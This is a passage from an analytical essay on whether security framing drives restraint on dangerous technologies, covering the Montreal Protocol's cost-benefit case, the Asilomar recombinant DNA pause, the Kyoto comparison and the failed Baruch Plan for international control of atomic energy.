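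Congress also treated ozone as an environmental matter. The index to the 1987 Congressional Record, in GovInfo's *OZONE*, cross-references ozone to ecology and lists the Senate resolution on the negotiations under pollution. In Britain that November, a member of Parliament asked what the government was doing to protect the ozone layer, and a junior environment minister described control measures and cooperation between scientists, according to Hansard (1987). Individual legislators may have spoken more dramatically in debate, but the decision papers and formal measures indicate that the people who settled the American position before September 1987 did so without a security framing in the narrow sense.

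People were already discussing environmental security in those years, and the United Nations commission chaired by Gro Harlem Brundtland gave it a chapter in its 1987 report, *Our Common Future*. Security language about the atmosphere became more prominent after the protocol. A June 1988 conference in Toronto on the changing atmosphere had "global security" in its title, and its closing statement compared the possible consequences of atmospheric change to those of nuclear war. The following spring Jessica Tuchman Mathews, a former member of the National Security Council staff, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that national security should include environmental dangers. Both the conference and the article dealt with climate at least as much as ozone. Scholars disagree about whether this later language amounts to a securitization of ozone, but it came too late to explain the 1987 agreement and could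 have influenced only the later tightening.

### How far the treaty ran ahead of the proof

When delegates signed the protocol, scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole. Two research groups had proposed in 1986 that chlorine chemicals and icy clouds were responsible. In May 1987 researchers back from Antarctica reported evidence that the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) called "the strongest clues yet" that CFCs were destroying ozone there. *Protecting the ozone*, a journal article on the treaty, points out that publicity about the hole helped the negotiations, but the protocol took no account of the hole or its chemistry.

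American research aircraft were flying through the ozone hole that same September, and about two weeks after the signing the scientists announced their first results, which strongly implicated chlorine from CFCs. A panel organized by NASA reviewed the wider evidence and reported on 15 March 1988 that ozone was also declining over the northern hemisphere. The Senate had consented to ratification the day before, according to *Memorandum From the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Levitsky)*. The treaty therefore preceded direct evidence about the hole by weeks and a full review by about six months.

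The Montreal Protocol came well before most of the harm. The Domestic Policy Council told Reagan that most scientists expected significant ozone loss by 2040 unless governments acted, and skin cancers take years to develop after exposure. The 1978 aerosol bans rested on even less evidence, since ozone loss was then only a prediction, but banning spray cans required much less of industry than the protocol did. Ozone protection was therefore early relative to both the evidence and the harm, even though some damage had already begun.

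If governments had stopped at the 1987 limits, the ozone hole would have kept growing. In March 1989 European countries and the United States agreed to faster cuts, which developing countries at first opposed because of the cost of substitutes, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. The next month American environmental groups demanded more, citing EPA findings that the problem would get much worse under the existing controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989). Amendments agreed in London in 1990 and Copenhagen in 1992 turned the cuts into a phase-out and covered more chemicals. A fund helped poorer countries comply. By 2021 consumption of ozone-depleting substances had fallen 99.7 per cent from its 1986 level, according to Works in Progress.

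The 2022 international scientific assessment found that the ozone layer was on course to return to 1980 levels by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. The National Security Archive cites an EPA estimate that the treaty will prevent about 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. Restraint held and reduced the danger, so ozone meets every part of the definition of a precautionary success.

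### The pause on recombinant DNA

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned in 1971 to insert DNA from SV40, a virus that could make hamster cells grow uncontrollably, into the bacterium *E. coli*. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, telephoned to object because *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Berg dismissed the worry at first but gave up the experiment a few months later. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) recounts that when Berg described his plans that summer at a school for young biologists in Sicily, about eighty people argued until midnight. By one account, the Europeans, thinking of Hitler, wanted to discuss the ethics of engineering human beings, while Berg would have preferred to talk about health hazards.

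Berg's preference shaped what followed. In July 1974 he and other leading biologists published a letter asking colleagues to voluntarily stop two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one kind put genes for drug resistance into bacteria that did not already have it. The other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and can pass on. The signatories also urged caution about adding other animal DNA to bacteria and called for a meeting to assess the hazards.

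About 150 people met at Asilomar, in California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the estimated risk, and to leave some experiments undone because no available laboratory could contain them safely. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biology, issued guidelines based on this approach in June 1976. Low-risk experiments needed only good laboratory practice. Riskier ones required sealed rooms and filtered air, or weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. The rules were binding for researchers who took NIH money but voluntary for private companies.

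On the day the NIH released the guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing about a laboratory that Harvard wanted to build for the riskier work. Mayor Alfred Vellucci distrusted the university's assurances. Harvard biologists testified on both sides, with George Wald and Ruth Hubbard opposing the research. In July the council asked for a three-month pause, later extended, and had a group of residents, most without scientific training, examine the question. After months of testimony, the residents recommended allowing the work with somewhat stricter safeguards than the NIH required, and the council passed an ordinance doing so in February 1977. Concern for the health of people living nearby had led an elected body to limit a promising technology before anyone had been hurt.

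### What Asilomar left out

The organizers had ruled out discussing biological warfare from the start. David Baltimore told the participants that recombinant DNA was "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare", but that the meeting was not designed to deal with that question. But one working group, which included Richard Novick, a campaigner against biological weapons, thought military use might be the greatest danger and wanted the conference to call for a treaty banning the construction of altered microbes for military purposes.

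In the hectic final session, some participants repeatedly tried to add a statement that certain experiments should never be done. Baltimore explained that the organizers had left out the treaty proposal because opinion was split, and some people thought it raised a question about the right to free inquiry. Berg then offered a sentence about experiments too dangerous for the containment "available today", which the meeting adopted with few dissenters. This wording shifted the question from the purpose of the research to the quality of the laboratories.

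The narrow agenda made agreement possible. Several prominent scientists, including James Watson, opposed any declaration, and a dispute about military research could have led more to do so. The agenda also matched the powers of those involved. Laboratory heads could change how their staff handled bacteria, and the NIH could withhold grants, but neither had authority over the military. A treaty on biological weapons already existed and came into force a month after the conference. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) discusses the two events together.

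The drawback was that biologists did little to connect their new technique with the Biological Weapons Convention. Cobb notes that Meselson, whose arguments had helped to persuade Nixon's officials, was not at Asilomar. Soon after the conference, an official of the American arms control agency telephoned Baltimore, one of its leading organizers, to tell him that the convention covered the development of new biological weapons, which he had apparently not known. In 1980 the treaty's members formally confirmed that it applied to recombinant DNA. The Soviet Union had begun FERMENT, a secret weapons programme using the technique, before the scientists met at Asilomar. A resolution from the conference would hardly have stopped it, but because safety rules guard against accidents, the safety framing gave participants no reason to look for a deliberate weapons programme.

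### Limited stakes and the absence of a military rival

The ozone treaty shows that restraint doesn't always need a security framing. It was binding and early, it covered products in daily use around the world, and it worked. Andersen and colleagues, in retrospect, call ozone depletion an existential risk, so advocates could have appealed to human survival, but they succeeded without doing so. Recombinant DNA is weaker evidence because scientists began the restraint themselves and the hazard may have been small. Neither case tests the claim that a security framing makes restraint more likely. Stronger language might have shortened the stall of the early 1980s, for instance, or it might have antagonized the economists.

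Critics reply that governments had little to lose in either case. In GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, a discussion among scholars of environmental politics, Matthew Paterson remarks that nobody worried about having to use a different hairspray. Substitutes were within reach, and no country's defence depended on CFCs. The recombinant DNA pause delayed work at a few laboratories by several months. The critics say almost any respectable argument might have worked under these conditions, so the cases cannot show that health arguments would restrain a technology that a government thinks it needs against a military rival.

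Part of this objection confuses the size of a danger with the cost of avoiding it. Nearly a million deaths in one country is a large danger. The ozone negotiators also had rivals, though commercial ones. Americans feared that Europeans would gain from a lopsided agreement, and the Soviet Union initially opposed the second round of cuts. The health argument even outweighed a military objection in one small case, when Reagan included CFC-113 in the cuts against the Defense Department's wishes.

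That instance involved a solvent, and the 20 per cent cut left the armed forces most of their supply for years. Halons, for which the military case was stronger, were subject only to a freeze in 1987. The Soviet use of recombinant DNA is stronger evidence against the view, because it involved a military rival and health arguments had no effect on it. The critics are therefore right that ozone shows only that democracies can restrain a gravely dangerous civilian technology on health and environmental grounds, not that they would restrain one they believed their defence depended on. A fair test of that would need a case in which governments valued a weapon and the public feared for its health.

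## The view that costs, substitutes and verification mattered more than framing

Nixon gave up weapons that his officials thought were of little use, and Reagan approved cuts in CFCs after his economists told him that the benefits far exceeded the costs. Some scholars treat facts like these as the main explanation for restraint. On their view, governments accept a limit when they give up little, it serves their own interests and they can check that others comply. They then choose a framing that suits the subject, such as health for a chemical or security for a weapon.

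A simple inequality expresses the idea. A government has reason to accept a limit when

*B* > *C* + *pL*

where *B* is what the country gains from the restraint, *C* is the cost of doing without the technology, *p* is the chance that another country secretly breaks the agreement, and *L* is the harm that such cheating would do. Substitutes lower *C* and verification lowers *p*. For CFCs, *L* was mostly some lost sales and a slower recovery of the ozone layer, but for a weapon it could be defeat in a war. Framing has no term of its own, although it may influence how officials estimate the others.

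### What the ozone treaty was worth to the United States

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied this kind of explanation to ozone in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). He drew on the economist Scott Barrett, who argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2005) that states usually care only about their own interests, so a treaty has to change their incentives until cooperation pays. Sunstein took from Barrett's book a set of EPA estimates of what the Montreal Protocol would bring the United States, in 1985 dollars:

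| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | – | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
| Costs to the United States | – | $21 billion | $21 billion |
| Net benefit | – | $1,352 billion | $3,554 billion |
| Expected ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Expected ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

The benefits came from better health. Without controls, the EPA expected more than five million deaths from skin cancer by 2165 and more than 25 million cases of cataracts. It expected a 50 per cent cut in CFCs to reduce these to about 200,000 deaths and two million cases.

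On these estimates, the United States would have gained about $65 for every dollar it spent even if no other country had acted. Sunstein concludes that ozone was not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by refusing to act, whatever the others do. The treaty still nearly tripled the American benefit, because other countries' use of CFCs was growing and would have destroyed almost half the ozone layer by 2100 even if Americans had stopped using the chemicals.

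The gap between benefits and costs also explains why scientific doubt need not have prevented action. If the benefits the EPA estimated had only a 2 per cent chance of being real, the expected benefit of acting alone would be about $27 billion, still more than the cost. A government would not need to declare an emergency to justify acting on those terms.

The size of the benefits is disputed. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a group that campaigns against regulation, argues in *EPA's $32 Trillion Negligible Risk* that the agency grossly overstated the danger and that nobody had measured the predicted long-term rise in ultraviolet light. Sunstein gives a rough global estimate, based on a 1997 Canadian study, that the treaty would prevent 333,500 skin cancer deaths by 2060. The EPA expected it to prevent far more in the United States alone, partly because the agency's estimate runs a century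 longer. Even with this lower figure, Sunstein puts the benefits at about $1,130 billion and the costs at $235 billion.

The EPA finished its *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) eleven months after delegates signed the protocol, which is a better reason for caution. Reagan's officials had the Council of Economic Advisers' comparison before they decided, so it is better evidence of their motives, and it supported the same conclusion. Sunstein thinks an informal sense that the treaty would cost little and prevent many cancers was enough for most senators. He does not claim that they studied such analyses.

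### DuPont and the substitutes

The estimated cost was low largely because industry expected to find replacements. Industries that used CFCs had lobbied Congress, claiming that eliminating them would cost tens of thousands of jobs, according to the Los Angeles Times opinion article *Reagan made a massive environmental mistake. Trump is repeating it, only worse* (2018). But in 1986 DuPont, which had at first dismissed the theory of ozone loss, supported an international freeze.

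Sunstein attributes DuPont's change of position mainly to progress with safe substitutes, though he says the company's reasons remain unclear. CFCs were not especially profitable, and DuPont had its reputation to consider. American producers probably expected to do better than their foreign competitors in a market for replacements. DuPont wanted as many countries as possible to join the treaty, since other manufacturers could otherwise move production to countries outside it. European officials suspected that the Americans had already developed substitutes in secret.

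DuPont changed its position a year after scientists reported the ozone hole, so the timing does not prove that substitutes were decisive. British policy shows the influence of commercial interests more clearly. CFC exports earned Britain substantial foreign currency, and the government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the world's largest producers. When American officials argued in 1985 that the ozone layer might suddenly collapse, with catastrophic results, European leaders accused them of scaremongering. The warning was closer to a claim about survival than most of what American officials wrote in 1987, but it changed little in Europe.

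By 1990 ICI had realized it could make money from substitutes, and the European Community was calling for an end to CFCs by 2000. The British public had also become much more concerned, so ICI's new commercial interest was not the only cause.

The structure of the industry also helped. A few companies dominated production (International Science Council, 2022), so governments could plan the phase-out with the firms that had to carry it out. According to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*, only 46 countries ratified the treaty at first, but they included all the major producers. CFCs also mix through the whole atmosphere, so scientists can detect unreported emissions, as they have in recent years.

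### Trade limits and payments

Some countries could still have gained by staying out. If CFC factories had moved to countries outside the treaty, its members would have borne the costs without doing much for the ozone layer. Economists call this leakage. In Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009), Barrett explains that the protocol dealt with it by limiting each member's production as well as its consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. It also banned trade with non-members in the controlled chemicals and in products that contained them. The negotiators had intended to extend the ban to goods made with CFCs, such as electronic parts cleaned with them, but experts judged this impractical.

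Members never had to impose the trade ban. Barrett argues that non-members believed the threat because members were so worried about leakage that they would have carried it out.

India and China complained that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had used over 90 per cent of its CFCs. Sunstein adds that some poorer countries may have expected to gain less from the treaty, since skin cancer caused by ozone loss mainly threatens people with light skin. A 1990 amendment therefore required rich countries to cover the extra costs to poorer ones of giving up the chemicals. The Multilateral Fund, which made these payments, started with about $400 million and had received more than $2.5 billion by 2009. The payments removed the financial disadvantage of joining, and the trade ban penalised countries that stayed out. By 2010 all 142 developing countries had phased out CFCs and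 halons, according to the International Science Council.

Material interests mattered throughout, but they weren't fixed before the talks began. The negotiators wrote a treaty that changed them.

### The comparison with Kyoto

Supporters of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which set limits on greenhouse gas emissions for industrialized countries, also relied on environmental arguments, but its projected costs to the United States far exceeded the benefits. Sunstein uses projections by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, who expected the agreement to cost the country about $325 billion, in 1990 dollars, and bring it about $12 billion in benefits. That is about 4 cents in benefits for each dollar spent, compared with about $170 for the Montreal Protocol. Sunstein estimates that the United States would have paid the same amount for no significant benefit if it had made the cuts alone.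 Nordhaus and Boyer expected the agreement to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100, partly because it set no limits for China, India or other developing countries.

The Senate had overwhelmingly backed deep cuts in CFCs, but in 1997 it voted 95 to 0 against any climate agreement that would seriously harm the American economy or exempt developing countries from comparable commitments. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol but never asked the Senate to ratify it.

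European governments that had resisted action on ozone took the lead on climate, while the United States, which had led on ozone, resisted action on climate. The Kyoto Protocol required less of some European countries than it appeared to. Germany's emissions had already fallen by 10 per cent since 1990 because East German industry had collapsed. Russia only had to keep its emissions at their 1990 level, and they were already 30 per cent below it, so it could expect to profit by selling spare permits.

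Costs and benefits explain these reversals much better than framing alone. Both problems were environmental and scientists warned about both, so framing alone gives no reason to expect the reversals. Costs and benefits also explain why progress within the ozone treaty was uneven. Methyl bromide, a pesticide, damages the ozone layer too, but American farmers said they could not manage without it. The parties delayed its elimination by allowing exemptions where a ban would cause significant market disruption.

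The Kyoto figures are less certain than the ozone figures. Clinton's officials put the cost at $70 to $110 a year for an average family, whereas an industry-funded study put it at $2,700 per household. Barrett (1998), in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol*, calculated that the total benefits of the cuts should exceed the costs if countries made the cuts as cheaply as possible. Sunstein replies, in effect, that the outcome depended on what people believed at the time, and that most senators believed Kyoto was a bad bargain. But if beliefs about costs decide the outcome, people who can change those beliefs have some influence over it.

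The US choices on the two treaties also don't prove that it considered only itself, because a country that wanted to help everyone would have made the same ones. On the figures Sunstein cites, the ozone treaty was good for both the world and Americans, and Kyoto was bad for both. He relies instead on records of how officials decided, in which domestic effects were the main concern.

Kyoto was also weakly designed. It had no trade penalties, and its targets covered only five years, too short to persuade companies to invest in new power plants or vehicles. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), Barrett argues that tighter limits would not have made the treaty more effective unless it also enforced participation and compliance. If he is right, greater public alarm might have produced more ambitious promises without much more restraint.

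### Applying the test to weapons

The same reasoning suggests that governments will give up weapons with little military value and keep those they think they need, however strongly anyone warns about them. Restraint should also be easier when violations are easy to see. The American renunciation of biological weapons fits the first prediction. In the inequality, *C* was low because officials saw little use for the weapons, and the American nuclear arsenal also kept *L* low.

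The treaty's lack of inspectors mattered more in the Soviet case. Soviet leaders evidently saw more value in the weapons and could expand their programme with little risk of detection. The view therefore explains why the United States held back and the Soviet Union did not, although both signed the same treaty and accepted the same public reasons for it.

This view also offers an explanation for why the Baruch Plan of 1946 failed. Atomic bombs had enormous military value, and checking compliance would have required foreign inspectors inside the Soviet Union. The nuclear powers have kept their nuclear weapons, while most states have renounced biological and chemical weapons. If talk of survival were the main cause of restraint, nuclear weapons should have been among the first that states abandoned, because almost everyone accepts that they threaten humankind.

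Sears's theory can also account for this, since he expects national security to outweigh appeals to humanity when leaders think a weapon increases their country's power. The two explanations are hard to separate because each depends on what leaders believed the weapon was worth.

The theory also becomes circular if the only evidence that a weapon had little value is that a state gave it up, because no case could then disprove it. A fair test needs assessments made before the decision, such as the studies Nixon's officials wrote in 1969. The Defense Department's request to exempt CFC-113, which Reagan refused, also meets this standard.

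### How framing can change the costs

The main objection to this view is that earlier arguments partly shape interests. American shoppers cut demand for aerosol sprays by more than half before the 1978 ban, so aerosol makers had less to lose from it. Sunstein thinks people responded because skin cancer was easy to imagine, a protective shield around the earth was easy to understand, and switching cost them little. Regulation then reduced American CFC use further and gave producers a reason to look for substitutes. In 1983 the United States asked other countries to adopt the same ban, which by then would cost Americans almost nothing extra.

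Europeans could have switched deodorants as easily as Americans did, but in most European countries the public was fairly indifferent to ozone during those years, and governments gave more weight to industry. The technical cost of replacing CFCs in spray cans can hardly explain so large a difference. Public concern about health probably moved American consumers first, which then changed the interests of American companies. Britain's dependence on CFC exports explains part of the gap, but not why people in other European countries kept buying the sprays.

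Framing also affects what officials include in their calculations. In Sunstein's worldwide estimate, the treaty's benefits to fisheries, farming and materials come to $459 billion, about twice its costs. Including the prevention of skin cancer and cataracts raises the benefits to almost five times the costs. The American estimates depended even more on health. An official who saw CFCs only as a trade issue would have counted few benefits against the $21 billion cost.

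The EPA also had to decide how much weight to give deaths in the distant future. Economists usually reduce the value of later benefits by a fixed percentage each year, called the discount rate. At 1 per cent, a benefit a century from now keeps about 37 per cent of its value, but at 5 per cent it keeps less than 1 per cent. The choice of rate is partly a moral one. Sunstein notes that the analysts chose a relatively low rate, which he regards as a sign of some concern for future generations of Americans.

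This objection weakens the claim that framing merely follows interest. It does not support the claim that restraint needs a security framing, because health arguments persuaded consumers, and the benefits counted in the cost-benefit analysis were health benefits.

### Learning by experiment

Charles Sabel and David Victor question whether the costs were clear enough to decide the outcome. According to the International Science Council's summary, their book *Fixing the Climate* argues that the Montreal Protocol succeeded because it helped governments and firms learn what was possible. The negotiators began with what Sabel and Victor call a thin consensus. They agreed that ozone loss might be serious but knew little about how bad it would be or how to replace each use of CFCs. DeSombre likewise writes that both the harm and the cost of preventing it were uncertain when negotiations began.

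The protocol therefore left most practical questions open. Chemical companies and local regulators tried solutions in the industries that used CFCs, and governments reviewed the limits regularly as they learned more. A country that fell behind had time to correct the problem before facing any punishment. Sabel and Victor call this approach experimentalist governance. They think diplomacy mostly follows and supports practical problem-solving.

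Barrett describes a similar process, although he puts more weight on incentives. Committees that included people from the affected industries looked for alternatives to each chemical. Once an alternative existed, the parties could phase the chemical out, and because companies expected this, they had a reason to invent more alternatives. On this account, restraint helped produce the cheap substitutes it depended on. Governments could start before a complete phase-out was affordable, as long as they had a first step they could afford, a credible threat of later ones, and penalties for firms that refused to take part.

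The explanation fits the ozone history well, since the 1987 limits were modest and the parties tightened them repeatedly. It is harder to apply to weapons, because a government that relied on a poor inspection system might not discover the mistake until its rival already had the weapon, whereas a company that chose a poor replacement for a solvent could try another.

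## The view that security framing works against restraint

Talk of survival can make a limit on a technology more or less attractive. A limit is worthwhile if *B* > *C* + *pL*, where *B* is the gain from the limit, *C* is what a state gives up by accepting it, and *pL* is the danger of cheating. If officials come to fear the technology itself, they will value a limit more, so *B* rises. If they come to fear the rival, they will want the technology more and trust the other side less, so *C*, *p* and *L* all rise. Critics of security framing expect fear of the rival to prevail, because the people who handle security are used to thinking about enemies.

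### The wrong institutions

By 1990 several American writers and politicians wanted to treat environmental damage as a threat to national security. Senator Al Gore proposed a "strategic environment initiative", and Congress adopted a $200 million plan by Senator Sam Nunn to use military facilities for environmental monitoring and research. The political scientist Daniel Deudney objected to this approach in *The Case Against Linking Environmental Degradation and National Security* (1990). He published a shorter version in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* the next year. *Reading Old Magazines* (2009), a post by the Washington defence think tank CNAS, treats his essay and Mathews's *Foreign Affairs* article as the two sides of the debate.

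Deudney described four differences between environmental damage and military threats. The first is the type of threat. Disease, accidents and hurricanes also kill people, and if every such cause were a security threat, the term would explain nothing. The second is the source, since pollution crosses borders and often harms people in the country that produces it. Third, polluters usually don't intend harm as attackers do, but are trying to grow food or make a product. Fourth, armies are secretive, centralized and trained to destroy, while environmental repair depends on changes in farming, building and waste treatment that involve almost everyone.

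Deudney also distrusted the emotions that come with national security. They draw on memories of war and a division between "us" and "them", so Americans might grow angrier about deforestation in Brazil than about the forests they had cleared themselves. A sense of crisis rarely lasts, and it encourages hasty projects such as the synthetic fuels programme politicians proposed during the 1970s energy crisis. He thought wars over resources or pollution were unlikely, but would become more likely if governments adopted a national security mindset.

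The ozone treaty gives his argument some support. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Greening of National Security?*, the political scientist Marc Levy thought that a security label would change neither the analysis of ozone loss nor the remedy, and might draw attention to the cost of acting. He suggested that the American response worked so well partly because people saw ozone loss as a "public health and chemical hazard problem". Security institutions can also prepare for the wrong danger. Hough (2026) recounts in *Securitizing the Environment in Human Terms* that when Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, much of the first federal relief shipment was supplies for a chemical terrorist attack.

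Hough nevertheless wants to keep the word "security" and apply it to people instead of states. Pollution kills more than 10 million people a year, he writes, about 100 times as many as war, terrorism and other political killing combined. A government that meant to keep its people safe would give pollution far more attention than governments do now. Defining security this way answers Deudney's worry about armies but gives up most of what makes security framing distinctive. Hough says that slow environmental emergencies need gradual responses involving as many people as possible, which is close to an ordinary health framing.

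A better reply to Deudney is that he was writing about pollution. Governments build weapons deliberately, for use against other governments, and armed forces already own them. Nixon could not have given up biological weapons without involving the Defense Department. Deudney's argument is therefore a good reason to keep the military out of regulating the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans, but it is much less useful for deciding how to limit a weapon.

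### Who gets to decide

Wæver objected to security framing, even for military dangers, because it gives those in power control over the issue. They can declare a security problem for their own purposes, which lets them change the rules when campaigners push for something the government opposes. He also traced the logic of security to war, in which each side's will is tested and each has reason to commit everything it has. Applied to other issues, this logic encourages escalation where people might otherwise have bargained. He therefore asked whether it might often be better to return an issue to ordinary politics, which he called "desecuritization".

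In the American debate on CFCs, ordinary politics meant that sceptical economists could examine the evidence and change their minds, and negotiators could plan to revise the limits later. However, ordinary politics also left CFC controls stalled for several years in the early 1980s. Outsiders as well as officials talk about survival, and outsiders can use this language to force a secret subject into public debate, as atomic scientists did after Hiroshima.

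Hobson and Corry argue that the problem remains when humanity replaces the nation as the thing to be protected. Someone still has to define what humanity is, what threatens it and which measures are justified, and powerful states are likely to do so in their own interest. Earlier rulers excluded people they called savages from "humanity" and committed violence in humanity's name. Treating everyone as one endangered population can also hide that some groups create much more of the risk than others, and that some are much more exposed to it.

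Hobson and Corry see a further danger in moving from threats to risks. Because a risk may be distant and uncertain, a government could justify almost anything as a way to prevent it. Their main example is *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered worldwide surveillance as a way to stop small groups from using some future technology to cause mass destruction. They fear that a global security elite would run such measures within the existing hierarchy of states.

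Hobson and Corry's objection applies most to dangers that anyone could create with common materials. If the danger comes from a few large facilities, inspectors can watch those sites without watching whole populations. A treaty can also share power and costs, as the Montreal Protocol did when rich countries paid poorer ones to give up CFCs. Still, Hobson and Corry give good reason to doubt that an appeal to humanity is harmless just because it names no enemy.

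### The failure to control atomic energy

The attempt to put atomic energy under international control is the main historical case for this view, because leaders heard both kinds of survival claim about the same weapon. The United States began its full-scale atomic project in 1942 because it feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had learned that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the work continued at full speed. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, left when he learned this. He later recalled that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had said at a dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then American allies.

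Other scientists feared the weapon itself. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr thought that the Allies should tell the Soviet Union about the project before the bomb was ready, since a surprise would destroy the trust that any later agreement needed. In 1944 he warned of an arms race and put his case to Winston Churchill, who was hostile, and to Franklin Roosevelt, who seemed sympathetic. That September, in a secret memorandum, the two leaders rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb as a step toward controlling it. They also treated Bohr as a possible security risk, calling for inquiries to make sure that he was not leaking information to the Russians.

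In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the science administrators who oversaw the atomic bomb project, warned Secretary of War Henry Stimson that any country with good scientists could catch up in three or four years. They favoured sharing information internationally and letting inspectors visit laboratories. In May 1945 the army's chief of staff, George Marshall, raised the idea of inviting two Soviet scientists to the first bomb test. James Byrnes, soon to become secretary of state, objected that Stalin would then ask to join the project. In June a group of Chicago scientists led by James Franck urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place, arguing that a surprise attack on Japan would make an arms race harder to prevent.

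After the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the scientists could make their case in public. They lobbied Congress and published *One World or None* (1946), a best-selling collection of essays on the danger. Their campaign helped defeat a bill that would have given the armed forces a large role in atomic research, and Congress created a civilian commission instead. In September 1945 Stimson advised Truman to approach Moscow directly. If the Americans negotiated with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip", he wrote, Soviet distrust would grow. Truman's cabinet was split on this, and he sought a broader agreement through the United Nations, whose General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946.

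The American plan began as a report by a group under Dean Acheson, the undersecretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power authority. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of its ideas. The group thought it unsafe to rely on inspectors to police atomic plants run by governments, since the same plants could serve peaceful and military purposes. It proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run the dangerous plants, leaving safe activities to countries. Any uranium mine or dangerous plant outside the authority's control would then be a plain violation, which would make cheating harder to hide. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would have time to respond.

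While the group was working, American fear of the Soviet Union grew quickly. In February 1946 the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that had sought atomic secrets, and in March Churchill gave his "iron curtain" speech. Congress tightened the secrecy rules in its atomic energy bill, and the law Truman signed in August stopped the government from sharing atomic information even with Britain.

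Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. Baruch added punishments for violators and insisted that no great power should be able to veto them. On 14 June he told the commission that it had to choose between "the quick and the dead", a clear example of humanity security framing. Yet under his terms the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months, then work out controls. He also refused to give up the veto.

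On 1 July, soon after the talks began, the United States exploded a bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The commission approved the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan stalled in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949. Throughout the talks, both governments had spoken of saving humankind but insisted on terms that protected them from each other.

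### Whether any framing could have worked

The obvious objection is that Soviet and American interests ruled out an agreement, however the issue was framed. The Soviet Union had no bomb, and Baruch's plan would have required it to open its territory and stop its own programme while the United States kept its weapons for a time and its knowledge permanently. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and the first Soviet reactor started up on 25 December 1946, five days before the vote. Truman told Baruch in July 1946 that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure that nobody else could arm against it. Given these positions, each side's fear of the other may have reflected the actual situation rather than the framing.

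Bohr's proposal is the best evidence on the other side, because he made it before the United States and the Soviet Union had settled into opposing positions. In 1944 they were allies, neither had a bomb, and the spy scandal had not yet broken. Telling Stalin about the project would have given away little, since his spies had already told him about it. Roosevelt and Churchill could not know that, but Bush and Conant had told Stimson that the American lead would be short. By keeping the secret, Roosevelt and Churchill therefore passed up a chance to learn whether Stalin might cooperate, at a time when they had little to lose by trying.

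Stalin probably would not have accepted an early American offer of international control. His own programme had begun on a small scale by 1943, and he had reason to want a bomb as long as the Americans might build one. National security framing therefore does not seem to have caused the failure by itself, but it does seem to have kept American leaders from making an offer when they would have given up the least by doing so. The case is also evidence against expecting an appeal to humanity to be enough. Eminent scientists made that appeal to leaders, and the American delegate repeated it before the United Nations, but no agreement followed.

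### Forests, climate and the Security Council

Security language has also caused trouble in environmental politics. In *The Securitization of Global Environmental Policy*, Gordeeva (2022) compared the 1992 Rio conference and the international arrangements on climate change, ozone and forests. She weighed the effects of securitization against those of national interests and the complexity of each set of arrangements. She found that security language succeeded in "raising the stakes" but also provoked conflict, among governments in the negotiations on a forest convention and between governments and the international arrangements on climate change. Hough quotes her verdict that environmental securitization is "a dangerous and overall counterproductive undertaking".

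Four cases can show that security language and conflict occurred together, but they cannot easily show which caused the other. Countries with large forests had reasons to resist a convention however it was framed, since it might have restricted how they used their own land and timber. The ozone case also fits this view poorly. The officials who settled the American position in 1987 rarely used security language, and the treaty kept getting stronger as such language became more common.

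Attempts to bring climate change before the United Nations Security Council illustrate the conflict. The council can impose sanctions and authorize force, and five countries hold vetoes there. Britain arranged the council's first debate on climate in April 2007. A speaker for the Pacific island states compared the danger they faced to that of guns and bombs, while the G77, a large group of developing countries, complained that the council was taking over work that belonged to bodies in which every state had a voice. The G77 still held this position around the Rio+20 summit of 2012. According to *Environmental Securitization Within the United Nations*, it defined climate change as a development issue and refused to accept it as a legitimate concern of the council.

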